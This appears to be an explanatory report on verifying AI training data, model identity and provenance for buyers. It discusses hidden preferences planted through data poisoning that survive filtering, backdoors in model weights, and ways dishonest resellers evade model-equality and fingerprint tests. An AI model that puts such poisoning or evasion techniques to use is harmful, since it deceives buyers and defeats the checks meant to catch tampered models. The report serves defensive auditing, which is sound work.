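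*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that transfer can occur between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, but is usually much weaker than between related models. The original study had found no transfer between unrelated models, which would have limited the danger. In one family of small models, students that were copies of the teacher's base model acquired more of the preference than any untreated student in 97% of runs, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When student and teacher had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. The effect also appeared without LoRA, contrary to the claim that LoRA causes it.

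Tang and colleagues then replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched the originals only in how often each number appeared. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the same family of models and 5% to 36% in another. So part of the signal can be in the statistics of the whole dataset, and a filter that judges one example at a time may find nothing. Comparing the frequencies with those of a clean dataset might reveal something, but the buyer would need to know what clean data from the same source looks like.

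A preference for cats is harmless, and people don't typically buy lists of numbers as training data. But Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted a hidden preference in ordinary-looking instruction data, and it survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

A buyer of data of this kind learns more from knowing which model produced it than from reading it. The risk is probably greatest for someone who trains a model on text from a tampered copy of the same model. A buyer who believes that people wrote the text has no reason to ask which model produced it, so misdescribed data can be a security problem as well as poor value.

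### Machine work sold as human work

Like freelancers who secretly use a chatbot, model developers make claims about their data that are hard to check. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers' descriptions of their training data in model cards tended to be general and unverifiable.

Nobody appears to have measured how often vendors sell machine work as human work. A researcher could do so by ordering human-written text from a range of vendors and testing it, much as Forsyth and colleagues bought turmeric. The test would be the weak point. Many machine-text detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words. Predictability is a proxy, like nitrogen in milk, so a detector can mistake plain human writing for machine text, and a dishonest vendor may evade it by asking the chatbot for a less predictable style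 or editing the result.

An unreliable detector can still give a useful estimate for a whole delivery. If s is its sensitivity and f its false positive rate, the share of machine-written text is approximately:

(share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written texts, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 1,250 texts in a delivery of 10,000. The formula gives a machine-written share of 10%. But 450 of the flagged texts would be human-written, so the buyer couldn't fairly refuse to pay for every flagged text. The estimate also depends heavily on f. If the freelancers write in a second language and the detector wrongly flags 10% of their work, the true share is only 3.6%. The buyer should measure f on texts that similar people wrote under supervision, as food chemists calibrate their tests on authentic samples.

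No detector can help with the warehouse company's labels, because a label such as "refund" looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it. Buyers of labelled data usually hide some questions with known answers among the real ones, and give the same message to several freelancers to see whether they agree. These checks catch people who click at random, but not someone who uses a good chatbot, who may even score better than an honest but tired colleague. If several freelancers use the same chatbot, they will agree even when it is wrong, and the buyer will mistake the agreement for quality.

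Recording how long each answer takes, or whether a worker pastes in text, gives more direct evidence of whether the worker or a chatbot wrote the answer. A determined cheat can wait before answering and retype the chatbot's text, but that uses up much of the time cheating was meant to save.

Even if a chatbot's labels are accurate, the company has reason to care. It is paying several times too much, and it may be using the labels to find out where a chatbot goes wrong, which labels from a chatbot can't show.

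### Checking quantities instead of content

Food auditors can detect some fraud without testing any food. In a mass balance, they compare the amount of an ingredient that a company bought with the amount of product it sold. A mill that gets 75 tonnes of flour from 100 tonnes of wheat can't honestly sell 90 tonnes of organic flour if it bought only 100 tonnes of organic wheat. The auditor can detect this fraud without knowing what the other 15 tonnes are. The method fails if the purchase records are false, or if the fraud is small enough to pass as normal variation.

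Data is harder to balance because people can easily copy it or generate any amount of it with a model. But human working time is limited, so a buyer can compare the hours worked with the number of labels delivered. Suppose a vendor delivers 60,000 labels and a careful person needs 30 seconds for each, or 500 hours in total. If the payroll shows only 150 hours, people can have produced at most 18,000 of the labels. This check would expose a vendor that replaced its staff with a chatbot, but not freelancers who bill for the full 500 hours and let a chatbot do the work. It also requires a contract that lets the buyer see the payroll.

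A similar calculation applies to model training. The number of arithmetic operations is roughly:

6 × parameters × training tokens

For Souly and colleagues' largest model, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, this comes to about 2 × 10²² operations. If a developer declared that amount of data but its computers had performed 3 × 10²² operations, the developer might have trained on a large undeclared dataset. The 250 poisoned documents would add only 0.00016% to the total, which no auditor would notice, so mass balance is nearly useless against sabotage even though it suits fraud for profit.

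### Proving what a model was trained on

In a stricter audit, the auditor repeats part of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains how this could work under an earlier scheme called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in each interval. The auditor starts from one set of saved weights, trains on the recorded data and checks whether the result is close to the next saved set. A large difference means the record is false. Repeating every interval would take as much computation as training the model again, so an auditor would normally repeat only some.

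*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops this into "proof-of-training-data", which is any procedure a developer can use to convince an outsider that particular data produced particular weights. One of the paper's tools makes the developer commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training. This makes it harder for a dishonest developer to search for random choices that produce a convincing false record. It might also help against the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a model's random numbers, if the attacker could not choose the seed.

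Another tool works because a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen. If a document is listed in the record as training data for a certain interval, the weights saved at the end of that interval should predict it unusually well. If they don't, the developer probably left it out of training. In experiments, the team's procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all known attacks on proof-of-learning.

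Small additions are harder to catch than missing data. If the developer saved the weights 1,000 times and hid undeclared documents in one interval, an auditor who reran the training for 20 random intervals would have a 2% chance of including the right one. Even then, rerunning training rarely gives exactly the same weights, because processors round numbers differently, and the effect of a few documents might be too small to stand out from those differences.

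These procedures also don't check the data itself. They could show that a developer trained on the file called "human-labelled messages", but not that humans labelled the messages. They need the developer's cooperation, too. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* predicted that commercial concerns would make developers reluctant to hand over training records that include the model's weights.

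## How can a buyer check which model it has been sold?

The warehouse software company has two models to check. It pays an anonymous reseller for access to a leading developer's model, and it has downloaded a coding model whose card says it was built from a well-known one. The company sees only answers from the reseller's API, so it has to compare them with the genuine model's answers. With the downloaded model, it can also compare weights, which still show traces of the original model after a lot of further training. Both checks work well against a careless seller, but a seller who substitutes another model for only some requests, or who recognises test questions, is much harder to catch.

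### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so even a genuine API answers the same question differently each time. The buyer therefore has to collect many answers from both the API and the genuine model, and judge whether the two sets could have come from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a procedure for this. They took 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and had both sources continue each snippet about ten times. They measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both had the same token or character, then calculated:

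distance = average similarity within the genuine set + average similarity within the API's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the same model wrote both sets, two answers from different sets are on average as alike as two from the same set, so the distance is close to zero. To decide how large a distance is suspicious, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. The tester flags the API if the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones. This wrongly flags about 5% of APIs whose answers come from the same source.

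In simulations, the test typically detected changes such as quantising the model 77.4% of the time. It almost always detected when a different model had written the answers, except when both models were from Meta's Llama family. For example, it distinguished Llama-3.1 70B from the much smaller 8B version only 75% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to four Llama models, and 11 of the endpoints failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Microsoft's Azure and Together AI passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. But its answers were unusually similar to each other, which could mean that Perplexity ran the right model with less randomness.

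### Honest sellers who look dishonest

An honest provider can also fail an equality test, because providers run the same model in different ways. They choose the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and some add hidden instructions, called a system prompt. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, turned the randomness off and compared several providers' answers to 100 questions with answers from the researchers' own copies of the models. The answers never matched exactly, probably because processors and software round numbers differently.

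These differences can make a test give the wrong result. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the equality test on genuine models with various temperatures and system prompts, such as instructions to act as a customer support agent, and it wrongly flagged them in 29 of 30 trials. They were promoting a rival method, so they had no reason to tune this one carefully, but a buyer probably wouldn't tune it carefully either.

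One solution is to work out in advance how much honest providers vary. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run their own copy of the advertised model with 16 to 19 combinations of settings that an honest provider might use. They then measure how surprising each of the API's answers is to that copy:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

An answer's surprise is the sum of the surprise of its tokens, and a token is more surprising when the copy gives it a lower probability. Changing the temperature shifts all the answers' scores together, so the method first finds the temperature at which the scores average zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the API if there are more than legitimate settings would produce.

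On 26 honest endpoints, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. But the method usually flagged one provider that openly adds its own system prompt, so a buyer should ask about such changes before accusing anyone. The method also needs the model's weights, which the warehouse company can't get for a proprietary model.

### Questions that give a model away

The simplest way to fingerprint a model is to ask its name, but a seller can instruct any model to give a different one. Cai and colleagues did this with one line in the system prompt, although some models occasionally contradicted it.

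LLMmap, the method behind the fingerprints in the shadow API audit by Zhang and colleagues, sends eight fixed questions and uses a trained classifier to identify the model from the answers (*Say Shibboleth*, 2026). *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses single-token answers instead. When a model is given the same prompt repeatedly, it favours certain tokens, and the pattern differs from model to model. Across 165 models, the full test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, which means that at the cut-off where the two error rates match, it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. A shorter version with roughly a hundred requests had an error rate below 11%.

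Fang and colleagues identify a model by asking it about obscure facts. These fall between facts that every good model gets right, such as the height of Mount Everest, and facts that no model reliably gets right, such as the height of a nameless hill. A particular model answers questions about these in-between facts the same way each time, even if the answer is wrong. A wrong answer shared by the purchased model and the advertised one is good evidence that they are the same, because another model would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

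The tester first has the official model generate many such questions, all with numerical answers. The tester then asks the model each question again with different wording and settings, and keeps those that always get the same answer. In trials with four models, each model repeated its own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time. The tester flags an API if its answers differ from the recorded ones more often than the official model's own inconsistency can explain.

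The method detected all 155 substitutions that the team tried among 16 models. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models, while LLMmap wrongly flagged five of the 16. The method also raised no false alarms in another 28 tests of genuine models in September 2026. By the calculation used earlier for Microsoft's scanner, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 7% after 44 tests without a false alarm. One audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model, cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions.

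The team then tested 28 endpoints at six resellers and flagged seven, two of them borderline. Six of the seven were sold as Anthropic's Claude models. In the clearest case, an endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the recorded answers 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the real model. No endpoint for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash failed. Seven resellers offered Opus at two prices. The cheaper version failed at five of them and the more expensive version at one.

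These results fit the economic predictions better than the shadow API audit's results did, because most failures involved the two models with the highest official prices, and the cheap versions did worse. Both samples are small, and Fang and colleagues do not claim to know why any endpoint failed.

### Benchmarks and token probabilities

Buyers often compare an API's benchmark score with the published one, which can expose a large downgrade. On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, Cai and colleagues measured 78.2% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 62.8% for one with eight billion. But quantising the larger model lowered its score only to 77.8%, a drop too small to notice in a single run. The seller can also blame a slightly low score on the sampling temperature.

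A steady benchmark score doesn't show that a model is unchanged. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far answers from companies that host open models departed from a reference. The departures had little detectable relationship with accuracy on a benchmark of hard science questions. A buyer who only needs correct answers to such questions may have lost nothing, but can't assume the same about other tasks.

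Some APIs also return the probability that the model gave to each token. A buyer with the genuine weights can calculate what those probabilities should be, and Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software-only check. It can even reveal quantisation, although differences in hardware and software also change the probabilities slightly. However, the seller decides whether to supply them. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock returned none.

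*DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based uniformity test that needs only text from the seller. For each question, the buyer gets one answer from the API and about 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks all the answers by the probability the copy assigns to their tokens. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. Over many questions, a cheaper model's answers bunch together at some ranks.

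A cooperative seller could make checking much easier by using a random seed that the buyer knows, because the buyer could then rerun a request and expect almost the same answer. But an anonymous reseller has little reason to agree to this.

### What a dishonest seller can do

Cai and colleagues examined three ways to avoid detection: quantising the right model, swapping only some requests, and treating suspected tests differently. The table gives their results, and some inferences where they ran no experiment.

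| Check | Quantised version of the right model | Only some requests swapped | Seller recognises the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | Fails, because the name is the same | Misses most swaps | Fails |
| Classifier trained on writing style | Fails: about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing | Each swapped answer is hard to pick out alone | Depends on whether the requests look ordinary |
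| Model equality test | Mixed results, depending on the model | Fails at 20% when the substitute is a quantised version | Repeating the same prompts may give it away |
| Benchmark | Usually fails | The score moves closer to the genuine one | Fails, because the questions are public |
| Token probabilities | Usually works | Should expose the swapped answers | The seller can return genuine probabilities for tests only |

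The equality test did much worse here than in Gao and colleagues' simulations. On the smaller models, its sensitivity to quantisation stayed below 20%.

Of these problems, a seller recognizing the test questions is the hardest to solve with better statistics. A reseller that spots LLMmap's eight questions can forward them to the genuine model and send everything else to a cheap one. Fang and colleagues' questions are harder to spot because each tester can generate new ones, and the method still worked when the questions were rewritten as ordinary requests. The warehouse company could also mix test questions into its normal traffic at random times. A seller could still train a cheap model to imitate the expensive one's fingerprint. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a demonstration of this called GhostPrint.

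Some users can't run any of these tests, which require either the official model's weights or its answers. Researchers who use shadow APIs because they can't buy from OpenAI, for example, have no legitimate way to get a reference sample of answers from its closed models. Somebody else would have to collect one and share it.

### How many requests does it take to find a 20% swap?

Suppose a reseller sends 20% of the warehouse company's requests to a cheap model and the rest to the model the company paid for. The number of test requests the company needs to detect this depends on whether the cheap model ever gives answers that the other would almost never give.

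If it does, the company only has to see one. Let r be the share of requests swapped, t the chance that a swapped answer is recognisably wrong for the advertised model, and n the number of test requests. The chance of catching the reseller is:

1 − (1 − r × t)ⁿ

With t at 50%, the company needs five requests for a 95% chance of catching a complete swap. It needs 29 if the model is swapped on 20% of requests, and 119 if it is swapped on 5%.

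If the two models give the same kinds of answer but in different proportions, the company can't tell them apart from a single answer and has to compare averages. Swapping the model on 20% of requests moves the average only a fifth as far as swapping it on all of them. Because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, the company needs 25 times as many (5²) to detect the smaller swap. If 40 requests are enough to detect a complete swap, detecting a 20% swap takes about 1,000.

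Zhang, Zhang and Qin proved that both patterns occur and measured which is more common. In their method, IRIS, they prompt models for random numbers, because language models' choices aren't truly random and are skewed differently in each model. They compared 17 models sold through OpenRouter, using strings of eight digits. For a typical pair that could be told apart, they needed about 8 requests to detect a 40% swap, 16 for 20%, 32 for 10% and 64 for 5%. Halving the swapped share doubled the number of requests, as in the easier case.

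These figures are optimistic for a buyer because they measure how well the scores separate honest from dishonest sellers, not how well a finished test performs with a fixed limit on false alarms. The finished test used 80 requests and caught 85% of the 30% swaps, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. It covered only 218 of the 272 possible model pairings. In the other 54, either the two models were too alike, often because they belonged to the same family, or the advertised model had no distinctive output patterns. When Fang and colleagues ran IRIS themselves, it wrongly flagged four of 16 genuine endpoints.

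Mei and colleagues' results show that detection depends heavily on which model is substituted. They tested an API advertised as serving Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, using ordinary requests and answers of up to 30 tokens. The percentages are the method's sensitivity.

| Substitute | Share swapped | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 5% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
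| Qwen3.6-27B | 10% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 5% | 52% | 76% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sending more requests doesn't always help. With longer answers, the method almost never detected the previous release when it came from Alibaba's own platform, even with 400 requests and a 25% swap. Heavily quantised endpoints also passed when the answers were short.

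Food chemists have a similar problem with diluted honey. Corn and sugar cane contain slightly more carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon, than the flowers that bees mostly visit. Because syrup lacks protein, chemists can detect added corn or cane syrup by comparing the carbon in the honey with the carbon in its protein. Under the standard test, honey counts as adulterated only when corn or cane supplies at least about 7% of the sugar, because smaller differences can be natural. The test doesn't detect rice or beet syrup, since those plants have much the same carbon as the flowers. A honey seller can therefore avoid detection by adding less syrup or using one made from rice or beet. Similarly, a model reseller can swap the model on fewer requests or substitute one closely related to the advertised model.

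A reseller that swaps fewer requests also gains less. The hypothetical reseller that gained $45,000 a month from a complete swap would gain only $9,000 from a 20% swap. The customer might need 25 times as many test requests to detect the smaller swap, but a basic audit costs a dollar or less, so the larger one would cost about $25 at most, which a company with a large monthly bill can afford.

### When the developer checks the resellers

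The developer of an open model has the best reference copy, and its reputation suffers when other companies run the model badly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, began checking companies that host its Kimi K2 model after users complained about uneven quality. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each company and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. It tests tool calls, which are the model's requests to other software, such as a database search. It measures whether the model calls a tool in the same situations as the official version, and what share of the calls have the correct format.

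Moonshot AI's official API agreed with its own earlier decisions about when to call a tool about 76% of the time, because the model is partly random. Moonshot therefore accepted agreement above 73%. In November 2025, two outside companies hosting the "thinking" version of Kimi K2 fell below that, with 72.2% and 68.1%. Every tool call from Moonshot's own API had the right format, but only 84.6% of Together's and 85.8% of those from Google's cloud service did.

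A company can get poor results without having swapped the model. When Moonshot AI also tested vLLM, free software that many companies use to run open models, only 87.2% of its calls had the right format. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a broader version of the verifier, attributes many of the early complaints to wrong settings. Moonshot AI now gives hosting companies early access to new models so that they can fix problems before release, and it plans to rank their results publicly.

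The broader version tests how well the hosted model reads images, solves competition mathematics and writes code. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so it suits a developer or a large buyer better than a small customer. Moonshot competes with the companies it tests, which gives it a reason to make their services look bad. It has published the test program, so those companies can repeat the measurements. But it also published half of the original test requests, which a dishonest company could handle specially.

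The check is like a food brand buying its own products from shops to see whether they are genuine. It is poorly suited to anonymous resellers of closed models, who sell without the developer's authorisation.

### Comparing the weights of two models

The coding model's card lists a parent model, and the company can check this claim directly by comparing the two models' weights. A fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's. Two models trained separately have unrelated weights, even if they behave alike, because developers start training each one from random weights.

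The simplest test treats each model's weights as one long list and calculates the cosine of the angle between the lists:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the direction, so this test, which needs little compute, is enough for most cases on public hubs where nobody is trying to hide anything. It could have caught the kind of wrong model card that Ritch found.

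Someone who wants to hide the parent can scramble the list with the reordering trick that Ritch described. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers two kinds of test. One relies on assumptions about how the developer trained the model and gives an exact false positive rate. It makes copies of one model, for example by shuffling its units, that would be just as likely as the original if the two models were independent. It then compares the original and each copy with the other model. If the two models are independent, the original has a 1% chance of being more similar to the other model than all of 99 copies are.

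These tests correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairings of 21 open models. They still worked after long fine-tuning. A 1% threshold would be too loose for a search this size, since it would produce about two false accusations if none of the 210 pairs were related.

The other test allows for deliberate disguise and changes to the model's design. It first matches the two models' units by how they respond to the same inputs, so shuffling the units no longer disguises the model.

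*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a faster test that also survives this kind of disguise. In experiments with GPT-2 and even simpler networks, it perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from independent models. In a case study of public Llama 2 models, it correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. The test's score is also the same in both directions, so release dates or training records have to settle which model came first. Other disguises may also work, since *modelDNA* mentions attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust.

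The tests resemble DNA tests of fish. A laboratory compares a short stretch of a fillet's DNA with a library of known sequences, which identifies the species even without the head and skin. The test can't show what somebody added during processing. Similarly, if the coding model descends from the stated parent, it could still contain a backdoor, but the company would at least know which base model to use for Bulut's output comparison.

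### Testing ancestry from answers

Sometimes a suspected copy is available only through an API. *One Token Is Enough* reports that a flagship model sold under a company's own brand gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model. This match is strong grounds for suspicion, but the company might have a licence to use Qwen.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena compared how often two models choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, because much of language is predictable, so the researchers measured agreement between models known to be unrelated and flagged pairs that agreed much more often than that. Across more than 600 models with up to four billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the models they flagged were derived from the suspected parent, and they found 80% to 90% of the derived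 models. Heavy retraining lowers the agreement, which makes a derived model harder to distinguish from an unrelated one.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the original developer's training data to test whether a suspect model descends from the original. Models tend to remember examples seen late in training slightly better than those seen early. If the suspect model predicts the original's late examples better than its early ones, it probably inherited that pattern, because a separately trained model would not be expected to follow the same random order. The test requires the developer's record of the order, and either the suspect model's token probabilities or a way to estimate them. In tests on more than 40 fine-tunes of open models, the evidence of descent was overwhelming in all but six.

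### Three disputes over copying

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the weights varied in certain parts of each layer, which gave each model a profile from its first layer to its last. The correlation between the two profiles was 0.927. According to *modelDNA*, the group's comparison correlations were about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models and above 0.9 for a model and its descendants.

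Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model. It said it had trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips and followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Members of the Pangu team objected that the same method gave high correlations for other pairs of models with separate origins. An anonymous writer who claimed to have worked on Pangu then alleged that the team had copied models, but offered no proof that outsiders could check.

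The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. A profile contains only a few dozen numbers, and models with similar designs and training methods may have similar profiles without sharing any weights. Comparing the weights themselves would provide stronger evidence, but Pangu's design differs from Qwen's, which rules out the simple cosine test.

The evidence was much clearer in a 2024 case. Users noticed that Llama3-V, a model from a student team that included two people at Stanford, resembled one from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The code was nearly identical apart from some renamed parts. The students' model could also read ancient Chinese characters on a set of bamboo strips, and made the same mistakes as the Tsinghua model. The Tsinghua team had scanned and labelled those characters itself and never published the data.

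The students first said they had borrowed only a component that divides text into tokens. Two of them later apologised, said the third had written the code, and withdrew the model. The private data worked like a tracer that a manufacturer adds to a product to recognise copies.

The third dispute concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but did not publish it. DeepSeek later wrote, in material accompanying a paper in *Nature*, that it had not deliberately put OpenAI's outputs into the training data for its base model, but acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

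### What can tests show about distillation?

Tests on weights can't detect distillation, because the new model copies the original's behaviour, not its weights. Thakur and Khoury's test correctly classed distilled models as unrelated to the models they had learned from. A farmed salmon has salmon DNA whatever it eats, but the balance of carbon and nitrogen isotopes in its flesh partly reflects its feed. A model's answers can similarly reflect what it learned from.

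However, similar answers are weak evidence of deliberate distillation. Two models may give similar answers because their developers used the same web pages, and chatbot answers are now common on the web. So DeepSeek's explanation could be true even if tests found traces of OpenAI's models in its own. The traces would show that DeepSeek's model had learned from text produced by OpenAI's models, but not who put that text in the training data or why.

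A developer can get better evidence by marking its outputs in advance. A watermark slightly favours certain tokens in a secret pattern that readers don't notice. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the pattern. With open models, they could detect these traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The method doesn't work on outputs released without a watermark, and rewriting the text before training on it may weaken the pattern.

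## What do signatures, component lists and hardware attestation prove?

A seller can supply evidence with a model or dataset, such as a signature or a record of how the model was built. This evidence can show that nobody altered a file on its way to the buyer, or which model is answering a request. It can't show that a model has no backdoor, because a dishonest publisher can supply genuine evidence about a model that has one.

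### Signatures

If the uploader publishes the coding model's hash, the warehouse software company can confirm that its copy matches. But an intruder who replaces the file on the download page can often replace the hash beside it. A digital signature lets the company detect the replacement, because the intruder can't produce a valid signature without the uploader's private key.

A model usually consists of many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign them all at once. The publisher hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The buyer's software recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to an online identity and records each signing in a public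 log. Publishers who use Sigstore have no long-lived key that an intruder could steal.

Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that the signature then doesn't cover templates and settings. Such a signature would have stayed valid after somebody poisoned the chat template, as in the malware found in November 2026.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises buyers to treat a signed statement as a claim by a particular person or company. The buyer decides whether to trust the signer before checking the signature, and trusts the signer less if the claim turns out to be false. This gives a well-known company a reason to be honest, but not somebody with a disposable account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Google and the model hub Kaggle automatically signed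 models with the uploader's account identity. That would expose an account pretending to be Meta, but a criminal using a new account under an invented name would still get a valid signature.

### How many models are signed?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and its *Model Signature Verification* explains how customers can check the signatures. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced that the company had signed all its Command models on Hugging Face. These publishers seem to be exceptions. The web page for *modelvet*, a small tool for scanning models, calls signing "essentially unadopted" on Hugging Face.

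Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face for 2026. The best older figures are in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues, 2024). Of the 2.02 million commits (saved sets of changes) it examined in Hugging Face repositories for 2023, about 1,240 (0.1%) were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. These figures predate OpenSSF's standard and cover a different kind of signature, so they don't give the current rate.

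On Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, 97.1% of files were signed, but only 72.9% of the signatures were valid. Most of the failures involved expired, missing or bad keys. Docker Hub provides a signing tool but doesn't require its use. Only 1% of items there were signed, but all of those signatures were valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no increase in signing after famous attacks or new security standards. The registries differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that to get more signatures, a hub should require them and provide a tool that makes mistakes difficult.

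### The signed model and the one people run

Many people who run models on their own computers use quantised copies, often made by someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature does not cover these copies. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that whoever makes a copy can sign it, but a cheat can sign a backdoored copy just as validly.

A buyer could repeat the quantisation and check that the result has the same hash. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantised models in GGUF, a common format. The original weights and other necessary data were available for up to 148 of them. None recorded the full build environment, including the compiler settings, which can affect how numbers are rounded.

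The two researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. They succeeded with one using only what the model cards disclosed. They reproduced seven exactly after supplying the missing compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model. Publishers could therefore make many copies checkable by disclosing a little more. But the check covers only the quantisation, so a correctly quantised copy of a backdoored model would pass.

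### Component lists

A component list, or AI bill of materials, is a machine-readable record of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and licence. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, now have fields for AI. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording each dataset's source, version, hash and size, and how the developer processed it. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, accurate lists would help buyers find the models trained on it.

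The publisher decides what to put on a component list and often has little information to include. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named a base model in their metadata and 7.1% named training datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to generate component lists for 97,940 of the hub's more popular models. The lists averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. About 39% named a dataset, and only 211 had a meaningful description of the model.

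Because the researchers generated these lists themselves, their study doesn't show how many publishers supply one. No such count appears to exist for 2026, though *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes adoption as limited. The completeness score is also a proxy test. It gives points for filling in a field, so a false entry can score as well as a true one.

### Build records

A build record identifies the source code and the automated process that produced a file. SLSA, a set of security standards for software, defines levels of protection for these records. At level 2, the service that builds the software signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing keys. A similar record for a model would describe how it was trained or converted.

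SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how attackers obtained valid build records for malicious software in May 2026. They proposed a change to TanStack, a web development project, and an automatic job ran its code. That code planted malicious files in storage that the project's release process also used. During a later release, the malicious code stole a temporary login from the computer's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious package files. The build records for those files correctly named TanStack's repository and release process.

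Level 3 isolation would have blocked this attack, according to SLSA. It would not have stopped a second attack in June, which Unit 42 (2026), Palo Alto Networks' security research team, attributes to a hijacked Red Hat employee account. The attackers used the account to add malicious code to the source, and the build service accurately recorded what it had built. At least 32 packages went out with valid records. A training service could similarly record, accurately, that it trained a model on a poisoned dataset.

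According to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), developers can now publish models from automated build systems without storing a password there. This removes a password that could leak, but the build system still needs protection because the TanStack attackers exploited a similar arrangement.

### Trusted hardware

None of these records helps an API customer, who never receives the model. Some processors can provide attestation, which is signed evidence of the software they are running. A customer could use it to check a model as follows:

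1. The provider loads the model into a protected area of the machine, which the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change.
2. The processor hashes the software in that area, and the software hashes the model's weights.
3. The customer sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the hashes and an encryption key created inside the protected area. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report.
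4. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the expected software and model.
5. The customer encrypts each request so that only the machine in the report can read it.

For large models, the protection has to include the graphics processor (GPU). *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's GPUs rely on a protected main processor for attestation and encrypt the data passing between the two. The H100, an older NVIDIA chip, leaves its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unprotected, but the next generation encrypts both.

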